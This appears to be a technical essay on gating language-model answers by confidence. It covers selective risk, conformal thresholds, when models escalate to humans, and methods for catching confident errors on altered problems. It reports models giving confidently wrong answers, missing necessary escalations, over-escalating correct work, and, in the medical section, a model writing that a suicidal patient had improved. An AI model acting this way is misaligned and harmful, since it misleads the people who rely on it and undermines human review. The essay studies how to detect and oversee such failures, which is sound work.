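An operator who tested the gate on ordinary cases would expect 2% of the passed answers to be wrong. The actual rate is 6.9%, and altered cases, which make up a tenth of the traffic, account for 74% of these errors. The operator could not detect this from coverage, because the gate passes about 89% of ordinary cases and 90% of altered ones.

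*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines *selective risk* as the average loss on the cases that a system answers. If every error counts as a loss of 1, this is the error rate among passed cases. With several groups of cases, it is an average weighted by the number that pass from each group:

$$R = \frac{\sum_g m_g R_g}{\sum_g m_g} = \frac{800 \times 0.02 + 90 \times 0.50}{890} \approx 0.069,$$

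where $m_g$ is the number of passed cases in group $g$ and $R_g$ is their error rate.

In this example, the operator would do better to have a person review everything. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a short formula for checking this. For a threshold $\tau$,

$$U = \text{coverage} \times (1 - R - \tau).$$

$U$ is zero for a system that never answers and positive only when accuracy among the answered cases is above the threshold. If the operator sets $\tau$ by the cost rule, multiplying $U$ by the cost of an error gives the average saving per case compared with escalating everything. On the 900 ordinary cases, accuracy among answered cases is 98%, so the gate saves money. On all 1,000 cases, that accuracy falls to 93.1%, below the 95% threshold. $U$ is then about −0.0165, a loss of 1.65 per case, or 1,650 in total.

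### When a higher threshold helps

The obvious response to too many errors is to raise the confidence threshold, which escalates some cases that used to pass. If a review counts as a loss of 5 and an error as a loss of 100, this is worthwhile when more than 5% of those cases are wrong. Whether that many are wrong depends on how confident the model is in its wrong answers on altered inputs.

The table continues the invented example. In both versions, raising the threshold makes the gate escalate another 200 ordinary cases, including eight with wrong answers. In the first version, the model is less confident in most of its errors on altered cases than in the other answers that passed. In the second, its confidence is above the new threshold for every altered case that passed the old one.

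| | Current threshold | Higher, altered errors less confident | Higher, altered cases at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases passed (wrong) | 800 (16) | 600 (8) | 600 (8) |
| Altered cases passed (wrong) | 90 (45) | 30 (5) | 90 (45) |
| Error rate among passed cases | 6.9% | 2.1% | 7.7% |
| Total cost | 6,650 | 3,150 | 6,850 |

In the first version, the change escalates 260 cases, of which 48 are wrong, and cuts the total cost by more than half. In the second, it prevents eight errors but requires 200 reviews. The error rate among passed cases rises because the gate sends mostly correct answers on ordinary inputs to review and passes every error on altered inputs. When confidence is measured by sample consistency, no threshold can stop a wrong answer that the model gives in every sample.

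Something like the second version happens in older image and text classifiers. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) covers five datasets in which a usual association sometimes fails. One task is to detect fluid around the lungs on a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who haven't been treated yet. These patients resemble altered problems because the familiar sign no longer goes with the usual answer.

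As Jones and colleagues raised the threshold, average accuracy among passed cases improved on all five datasets, but the accuracy of the group with the lowest accuracy often did not. When the model had to identify hair colour in photographs, this group's accuracy fell, so the model was more likely to be wrong about these people when it was more confident. On three datasets, including the X-rays, the worst group's results were mixed. On the fifth, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, a threshold that passed half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose more, from 77% to 95%.

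They explain this with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. Confidence here starts at zero for an even guess between two options. A gate with threshold $\tau$ passes right answers with a margin $M$ of at least $\tau$ and wrong ones with a margin of at most $-\tau$, so accuracy among passed cases is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{\Pr(M \ge \tau)}{\Pr(M \ge \tau) + \Pr(M \le -\tau)}.$$

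Suppose the margins in a group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the curve's centre is at +0.5, the model gets 69% of the group right, and a threshold of 1 raises accuracy to 82% among the cases that pass. If the centre is at −0.5, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%. If the centre is at zero, accuracy is 50% at every threshold. Jones and colleagues prove a more general result for symmetric distributions that also meet a condition on their shape.

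Claude Opus 4.6 got most of Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got most of them right, so the two models fall on opposite sides of this line. If their margins had this shape, a stricter gate would make the answers it passes on these riddles less accurate for Claude and more accurate for Gemini. This is a guess, because the study did not measure confidence and the riddles have more than two possible answers.

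### How models decide when to escalate

Some systems have no fixed threshold and let the model decide whether to implement its answer or escalate it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied how eight models make this decision. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model saw its answer and chose whether to escalate it.

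The researchers told each model how accurate a simple rule was on similar cases, so that they could measure its caution separately from its estimate of its own accuracy. For instance, they might tell it that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. They then estimated each model's *implicit threshold*, the accuracy at which it escalates half of its cases. The last column of the table applies the cost rule in reverse to show how bad an error would have to be for that threshold to be right.

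| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, if an escalation costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none is high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none is high enough |

The values above 100% come from fitting a straight line, and they imply that these two models would escalate more than half of their cases even if the predictions were always right. Model size doesn't predict caution, since the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini is much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Swapping one model for another may therefore change how often the system asks for help, even if the instructions stay the same.

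The researchers withheld the accuracy information and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated, rather than asking for a confidence number. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on some loan applications to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

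The researchers also tried to improve the decisions by telling the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold, and by turning on or increasing the models' reasoning. The table gives the share of cases in which the model made the better choice by that measure.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.0% | 64.7% |
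| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help Qwen3.5-9B, because its predictions improved but it also escalated less. The best results came from training the same model further on worked examples that show how to take the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose the option with the lower expected cost almost every time, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

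This training taught the model to do the arithmetic of the cost rule but not to estimate its own accuracy. When the researchers removed the accuracy information, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and the share of cases in which it chose the lower-cost option fell to about 84%. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, that share was only 48% to 68%.

An altered problem would put the trained model in a similar position. Nobody can tell the model how accurate it is on a newly altered riddle, and its accuracy on riddles in general would mostly reflect unaltered ones. If that general accuracy were 95%, the model would calculate correctly from a number that was wrong for the altered riddle.

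### Medical requests that change

*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests altered inputs more directly. It uses 40 medical scenarios, each in two slightly different wordings, with five versions of each wording, for 400 cases in all. The clean version has complete information. Each of the other four makes one change: a key fact is missing, an outdated summary repeats something no longer true, two pieces of information conflict, or a warning sign arrives after the request. The model must answer, ask for clarification, decline, or escalate to a person, and state its confidence from 0 to 1.

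A model should answer a routine request to refill a prescription. If the dose is missing, the model should ask for it, and if the patient then reports symptoms of too much thyroid hormone, it should escalate. As with an altered problem, a small change to a routine case changes the right response. But the scenarios are new, so the test shows whether models respond to the change, not whether a memorised original misled them.

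Five open models were tested with instructions to check for missing, outdated and conflicting information and for warning signs, and to treat a missed escalation as worse than an unnecessary one. The table shows the share of acceptable actions on each version and the share of necessary escalations that each model missed.

| Model | Clean | Fact missing | Outdated summary | Conflict | Late warning | Missed escalations |
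|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 9% | 91% | 0% | 5% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 28% | 94% | 12% | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 69% | 94% | 78% | 88% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70% | 44% | 61% | 41% | 19% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 84% | 78% | 48% |

Good results on clean cases did not guarantee good results on changed ones. Gemma 3 4B did better on most of the changed versions because it tended to ask for clarification whether or not it needed any. The safety instructions made this model worse at escalating, raising the share of necessary escalations it missed from 36% to 48%.

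Average stated confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model, and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. The AUROC of stated confidence for detecting wrong decisions ranged from 0.48 to 0.77. Zheng and colleagues tuned a gate that used only this confidence, weighting a missed escalation five times as heavily as an unnecessary one. The best setting they found did not change any model's actions.

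Some models described the danger but did not escalate. When the thyroid symptoms arrived late, Gemma named them correctly but then asked for clarification. After a patient disclosed suicidal thoughts following a visit, Qwen3-1.7B still wrote the note saying the patient had improved, with a confidence of 0.90. Jang and colleagues saw similar behaviour on altered puzzles.

These results come from testing small models, the largest with 9.7 billion parameters, on invented cases. One of the researchers decided which actions were right, and no clinician checked those decisions. The failure rates may therefore be quite different for current leading models in a real clinic.

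### Confidence that is always near 99%

A confidence gate can filter out errors only if the model's confidence varies. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is open to outside developers. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance (AUROC 0.47). Of 3,019 short answers with a stated confidence of at least 80, only 858 were right.

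A gate with a threshold of 80 would pass nearly every answer, and about 72% of those it passed would be wrong. With a threshold of 100, it would pass none. Thresholds in between would divide the answers almost at random. Pandey and colleagues conclude that an application built on the model has "nothing to gate on". The audit used trivia, exam questions and questions with false premises, so it doesn't show how the model's confidence responds to an altered problem. But the model's stated confidence hardly ever changes, so altering one word is unlikely to lower it.

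Sample consistency was a workable gate for the same model. The system sampled five answers to each question and responded only when they agreed closely enough. On 103 factual questions, this raised accuracy among the answers given from 42.7% to 82.8%, but the system answered only 28.2% of the questions. The gate cut wrong answers from 59 to five, but it also cut right answers from 44 to 24, and each question took five times as much computation.

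Even so, at 82.8% accuracy, acting without review is justified only if an error costs less than about six times as much as a review. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, having a person answer every question would still be cheaper.

### Whether handing over improves the result

The cost rule assumes that escalation fixes the problem. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibration Is Not Control* that two cases can have the same risk of failure even though only one is worth escalating. A stronger helper can still finish the task in one case, while in the other the agent has already made success impossible and the best choice is to stop.

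They define the advantage of an intervention $i$ at a given moment $h$ as

$$\tau_i(h) = Q_i(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h),$$

where $Q$ is the expected value of the outcome after each choice, minus its costs. (This $\tau$ is not a threshold.) A failure score describes only what happens if the agent continues, so it can't say whether the alternative is better.

The researchers tested this on household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated environment. They replayed an agent's run up to some point and then tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting from there. Among moments with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. No threshold on the predicted risk separated the moments when handing over was best from those when quitting was best well.

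A standard correction cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but the decisions based on it were no better than before. The correction changes the confidence scores but not the ranking of cases, so with a suitable threshold the same cases go through. Training the monitor to predict how well a handover would turn out, instead of how likely the agent was to fail, improved the decisions.

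Another test used GPT-5.4 as the helper on 300 new tasks. A controller trained on the results of handovers called the helper in 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%, while one that used predicted failure called it in 48% and succeeded in 37%. The gains were small on two sets of mathematics and reading questions, where the only intervention was to have the model check its own answer.

Fascendini and colleagues' riddles illustrate the same point with people. People scored about 30 points higher than models on the altered riddles but about 34 points lower on the originals, so escalating to people would raise accuracy on the altered riddles and lower it on the originals. A confidence gate could make the wrong choice on both, by accepting the model's answers to altered riddles that people can solve and sending people originals that they can't. A reviewer who knew the originals would do better on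 those, but might also be more likely to give the old answer when a detail changed.

### People and confident answers

Once a confident error passes the gate, the person who receives it is the last check. Research led by Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at UC Irvine, found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers (UC Irvine, 2025). The text may also give them little reason to doubt an answer. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the on-device model's confident right answers from its confident wrong ones using 15 visible features, such as length, hedging and stated confidence. It reached an AUROC of only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

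Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how people respond to wording alone. Bilingual participants saw hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with only the opening words of a model's reply, and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. When the opening expressed strong certainty, participants relied on the model 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. People tend to rely even more on plain statements with no expression of certainty, which is how models usually answer.

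In a separate test, 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers to exam questions were wrong. Multiplying this by the reliance rate gives a risk of about 7% that a strongly worded answer is wrong and a person relies on it. This estimate assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. It could be too low for altered problems if the familiar answer also seems right to the reader.

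Reasoning problems that invite a quick wrong answer come closer to this situation. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people check their first intuition. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, people's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), people were far more likely to reject wrong advice when they were rewarded for accuracy and given immediate feedback, but the wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

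Access to an AI answer can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, on which the AI advice was nearly always wrong. People declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it in the first of five experiments, and 44% and 3% in the second. Where the researchers measured confidence and offered no reward, access to AI raised confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while accuracy fell from 28% to 10%. Small payments for right answers and fines for wrong ones helped somewhat, but people with AI still declined far less often than people without it.

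Expertise reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

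Figures like these change the cost rule, because if the reviewer is wrong with probability $e$, the expected cost of escalation is $c_l + e\,c_w$ instead of $c_l$. With $c_w = 100$ and $c_l = 5$, escalating to a reviewer as accurate as the very experienced radiologists would cost about 23 per case. If the reviewer sees a wrong suggestion, the cost rises to about 60.

There is some evidence that doctors rely less on AI in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a classifier could not reliably tell whether a physician's notes were written after using the chatbot. This suggests the physicians did not simply copy its assessments. But the trial compared the notes as a whole and did not test what happened when the chatbot was wrong. None of these studies used altered versions of famous problems, so we don't know how often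 a reviewer would share the model's mistake on them.

### Errors that gates still remove

No safeguard catches everything, but gates do remove many ordinary errors. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a gate in which the model checks its own answer. When a gate based on average token probability passed 80% of one 7-billion-parameter model's answers to science questions, 36.9% of the passed answers were wrong. With the self-check, this fell to 27.1%. When errors were limited to 10%, the self-check raised the share of answers passed from 0.9% to 46.3%. Shidara and colleagues likewise found disagreement between answers useful for deciding when to defer on medical trap questions.

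The self-check helped less on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. When the gate let through 80% of answers, the self-check lowered the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while using the answer's total log-probability instead lowered it to 37.5%. A gate's success on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that it will work on altered ones.

Whether the reply holds also depends on how rare altered cases are. In the invented example, the gate saves about 2.7 on each ordinary case compared with escalating everything, and loses 40.5 on each altered one. It breaks even when altered cases are about 6% of traffic. If a review cost 20 instead of 5 and the gate passed the same cases, it would save 16 on each ordinary case and lose 27 on each altered one. It would then remain worthwhile until altered cases reached about 37% of traffic.

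## Ways to catch confident errors

To stop a confident error, a gate needs information beyond the model's confidence in a single answer. It could use statistics about the answer, the model's response to a changed input, a written list of conditions or a second model's judgement. Operators can also set stricter thresholds for risky groups of cases and have people check a sample of the answers the gate accepts. Researchers have tried only a few of these methods on altered problems, and those studies measured accuracy, not confidence.

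### Correcting confidence with popularity

Ni and colleagues, who linked confidence in wrong answers to familiar associations, used the same statistics to correct the model's confidence. They trained a small neural network on answers already marked right or wrong. It estimates the probability that an answer is right from the model's confidence, the popularity of the subject and of the answer, and the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. Across six models, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

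Most of this improvement doesn't depend on popularity. *Isotonic regression*, a standard method that maps each confidence level to the accuracy observed near it, reduced confidence in wrong answers to 0.305 and ECE to 0.038. Popularity does improve discrimination, though. When the network received the co-occurrence count as well as the model's confidence, its AUROC rose from 0.840 to 0.877. Popularity hardly helped on the basketball questions, where confidence in wrong answers was 0.382 with it and 0.388 with isotonic regression.

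The correction needs marked answers and a database for counting popularity. Ni and colleagues also had the models estimate popularity, but this kept only a small part of the gain. A gate chose correctly for 77.1% of answers without popularity data, 79.0% with the models' own estimates and 83.7% with the real counts.

The method would probably backfire on altered riddles. When ChatGPT was asked who directed a film, the name it gave appeared alongside the film in a median of nine articles when it was right and two when it was wrong. The network therefore learns to treat a strong link between question and answer as a sign that the answer is right. In the Monday riddle, the wording is most strongly linked to the horse, which is the wrong answer, so the correction could raise confidence in it.

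Puzzles and agent actions also lack the entities that the method counts. Wikidata has no entry for "he left three days later" or for refunding a particular customer. A company could instead count how often similar requests in its own records led to a refund. A high count would show that refunds are common for such requests, but not that this customer qualifies for one.

### Rewording the input

Another approach is to ask the same question in several wordings and measure how well the answers agree. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared this with repeating a single wording, using models that are now old. On trivia questions, asking GPT-3.5 six wordings once each gave an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.790 for one wording six times. Both methods need six answers, so the only extra work is writing the paraphrases. The gain was similar for the chat version of Llama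 2 but tiny for its base version, which suggests that further training had made the model's answers depend more on wording.

Some wrong answers stay wrong however the question is reworded. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* tested two open models on factual questions, using about ten paraphrases with varied instructions and sampling settings. Of the wrong answers, 62% became right in at least one version, but 36% stayed wrong in all of them, with no expression of doubt. For the median question in the 62% group, only 17% of 30 paraphrases produced a right answer from Gemma 3 12B, and 13% from Llama 3.1 8B.

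Adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" helped much more, reducing the share of errors on which the model never expressed doubt from 36% to 4%. These figures cover only questions that the model first got wrong, so they don't show how often the instruction makes a model withhold a right answer.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found similarly persistent errors on graduate-level science questions. Students wrote their own prompts and collected 50 answers to each question. In 77% of the results, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and in 48% of those, the majority answer was wrong. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every student who tested the question, although on average only two or three students tested each one.

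Rewording an altered problem can fail to expose an error because the new wording keeps the facts that make the familiar answer likely. Every faithful paraphrase of the Monday riddle still contains a cowboy, a Friday and a three-day stay. A model that always answers "the horse" would pass the test because its answer never changes.

### Changing the critical detail

A more direct test is to change the detail that decides the answer and see whether the model's answer changes too. If it should change but doesn't, at least one of the two answers is wrong, and the test detects this even if nobody knows which.

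*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this idea to pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and researchers can count these shared errors without an answer key.

The count misses errors where a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in ten pairs, and both also accept the true claim in six of those ten. The check reveals six shared errors and misses four. In tests of 15 open models, after a correction for their tendency to answer yes, the check revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

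This test can catch a model that gives the famous answer to both versions of a riddle, but it also flags the original version, where the famous answer is right. In Chen and colleagues' medical pairs, GPT-5 gave the original diagnosis to both cases in about 28 of every 100 pairs. The test would flag both cases in each of those pairs. If 5% of incoming cases were altered, it would flag about 19 correct diagnoses for every such error it caught. Reviewing those correct diagnoses might have some value, because a model that gives the same diagnosis regardless of the deciding finding may be right by luck.

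To test a model by changing one detail of an input, the tester has to know which detail matters and how the answer should change. This is easiest when a written rule decides the case. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days, a tester can change the purchase date from 29 days ago to 31 and see whether the agent still proposes a refund. Each test requires running the model again, and the agent must run in a simulation so that the altered request doesn't trigger a real refund.

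### Listing the conditions first

A prompt can also make the model write down what the task requires before it answers. Jo (2026) tried this on the car wash question in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, using a job-interview framework called STAR (situation, task, action, result). The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, put STAR inside the much longer prompt of a working interview-coaching product.

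| Model | Instructions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adviser, plus facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adviser, plus STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Adviser, plus STAR | 100 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Product prompt containing STAR, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
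| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Product prompt containing STAR, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

The added facts, including that the car was parked in the driveway, helped less than the STAR framework did. The framework's "task" step seems to have been decisive. In all 17 right answers with STAR on Sonnet 4.5, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three wrong ones, it wrote about getting the person there.

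Replies with STAR took 69% longer than replies to the bare question, but the adviser role alone accounted for most of the increase. STAR may also make wrong answers harder to correct. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected 19 of 20 wrong answers to the bare question and two of three with STAR, though three answers are too few to establish a difference.

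Jo blames the longer prompt's failure on instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial with the product, one reply began "Short answer: Walk" but ended by recommending driving, after working out that the car had to be there. This explanation is plausible, but the long prompt differed in many other ways, including telling the model to act as a job candidate, and Jo did not test the same prompt with only the order changed. Sonnet 4.6 was also not tested on the bare question, so it is unclear how much of its perfect score came from STAR. Both studies cover one question and one family of models, and neither measures confidence.

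For medical diagnosis, Chen and colleagues built a more elaborate system, ECR-Agent. It first proposes several diagnoses and separately lists the patient's findings as present, absent or not mentioned. It then searches medical sources for evidence that would distinguish the diagnoses, and checks which findings each disease should have produced. Each diagnosis $d$ gets the score

$$S(d) = w_m N_{\text{match}} - w_c N_{\text{conflict}} - w_s N_{\text{missing}},$$

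where the $N$s count matching, conflicting and missing pieces of evidence and the $w$s are weights. The model makes the final diagnosis using these scores, its first impressions and similar solved cases.

| Qwen3-32B | Originals right | Both cases right | Bias Trap Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |
| With evidence checking | 55.5% | 19.9% | 38.3% |
| With evidence checking and solved cases | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% |

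The share of pairs with both diagnoses right doubled, but the full system also got many more originals right, so more pairs counted towards the Bias Trap Rate. The share of all pairs in which it repeated the old diagnosis rose from about 17% to 23%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from better diagnosis in general, and a gate could receive more repeated diagnoses than before.

The full system also needs training cases with known diagnoses, up to three rounds of correction by GPT-5 per case, and literature searches. The training and test cases came from the same collection and covered the same 49 diseases, so the system may do worse on other diseases.

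### Using another model's confidence

A second model can judge the first one's answer without writing an answer of its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) give the second model the question and the finished answer, then read how probable it makes each of the answer's $T$ tokens. They combine these probabilities into a *perplexity*:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right).$$

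A second model can help catch confident errors by measuring the perplexity of the first model's answer. A perplexity of 1 means that the second model gives every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 10 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities is 0.1. High perplexity signals a likely error. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this method had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a score based on the first model's own token probabilities. It takes little compute because the second model only has to read the text once. All the models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and the method did worse on one set of trivia questions, where Llama 3 8B's own token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.772 for Qwen2.5 7B's perplexity on Llama's answers.

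*Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) extended the idea to agents whose developers hide their token probabilities. An open model reads the agent's context, the descriptions of its tools and the action it proposes. On hard programming problems, the open model's probability that the solution was correct had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. Sampling helped little with two of the agents, which repeated exactly the same tool call 94% to 96% of the time.

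Scoring an action typically took 123 to 159 milliseconds with a 14-billion-parameter model. When a gate passed only the highest-scoring half of the actions, accuracy rose by 5 points on one set of tool calls and 16 on another.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to remove the influence of values that are common whatever the request. For an action $a$, they calculate

$$\ln p(a \mid \text{full context}) - \ln p(a \mid \text{context without the request}).$$

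This would discount an answer that is likely regardless of the question, but not the horse in the Monday riddle, because the riddle itself makes that answer likely.

In one set of tests where the most natural-looking action was wrong, actions to which the model assigned a higher likelihood were less likely to be right. Reversing the score corrected this, after a check of its direction on cases already labeled as right or wrong. This can't work when original and altered problems arrive together, because reversing the score would correct it for the altered problems but make it wrong for the originals.

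### When the second model shares the error

Models often choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or when they were more accurate.

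Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they both accept a given false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two models each err on 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, they would share an error on 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, they would share an error on 9.8%, and with a correlation of 0.26, on 8.2%. Using one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The measured rates of shared error were 9.8% and 8.9%, respectively. With another type of probe, pairs from different families shared slightly more errors than pairs from the same family.

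*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports small gains from selecting models by a more detailed measure of diversity. Groups chosen this way produced fewer wrong majority votes than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, but the reduction on TruthfulQA's common misconceptions was only 0.18 per 100 questions.

A model's accuracy on altered problems may be a better guide when choosing a second model. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 14% of Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles wrong, and Claude Opus 4.6 got about 65% wrong. Even if Claude had missed every riddle that Gemini missed, Gemini would have been right on more than three quarters of Claude's errors. An operator can run the same comparison on altered cases from their own field.

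### Separate thresholds for familiar-looking inputs

If an operator could recognise familiar-looking inputs, the gate could apply a stricter threshold to them. *Conformal prediction* is a common way to set thresholds with a guarantee. It produces a set of answers instead of a single one, and the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A gate could pass a case when the set has only one answer and escalate it otherwise.

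To set the threshold, the operator takes $n$ cases with known answers and gives each one a score, such as 1 minus the confidence the model gave the right answer. For an allowed failure rate $\alpha$, the cutoff is the $k$th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is the 90th smallest. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If the new case is like the old ones, its right answer's score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being in the set.

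Conformal prediction assumes only that the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, according to *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026). This means that their order carries no information, as if someone had shuffled them together. The paper also points out that the standard method has no guarantee for subgroups. If 5% of cases are altered, the prediction sets could miss the right answer on every one of them and still contain it 90% of the time overall, provided they contained it in about 95% of the other cases. A guarantee for every possible input generally requires strong assumptions, so *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes guarantees for groups as a practical compromise.

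Setting a separate threshold for each group of questions can work, but it escalates many more cases. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* compared three ways of dividing the questions into groups.

| Thresholds set for | Share answered | Average risk | Trials over the risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions together | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
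| Each subject | 83.0% | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| Each subject and difficulty level | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0% |

When the mix shifted towards harder questions, the single threshold exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials, while the group thresholds stayed at or near the limit. Part of the lost coverage came from a strict statistical correction for setting several thresholds at once. Without that correction, the system answered 58.4% of questions and still never exceeded the limit in the main test.

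Small groups are also a problem. By the formula for $k$, a 5% failure rate requires at least 19 marked cases in every group, and a threshold set from only 19 would still vary a lot from sample to sample. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) found that merging similar groups makes thresholds more stable but weakens the guarantee for each group.

The greater problem is recognising altered cases in advance. A group of "familiar-looking" inputs would contain both original and altered problems. If originals dominated, the group's threshold would suit them rather than the altered problems, repeating the same failure on a smaller scale. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) adapts to new material by giving more weight to marked cases with similar meanings. For an altered riddle, those cases would probably include the original,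 where high confidence is justified.

An ordinary text comparison might do better for famous problems. A system could search a collection of known riddles or textbook cases for a close match, list the words that differ, and escalate any input that is close but not identical. It would catch the change from Friday to Monday without solving the riddle. It would also escalate harmless variants and miss inputs whose originals were not in the collection. It would be less useful for medical stories or customer requests, where no two cases have the same wording.

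### Reviewing by consequence and at random

An operator can check some actions regardless of the model's confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking only high-stakes calls, such as those that write data, issue refunds or delete something, although they did not measure the savings. A list of such actions is easy to maintain and doesn't depend on whether the input looks familiar.

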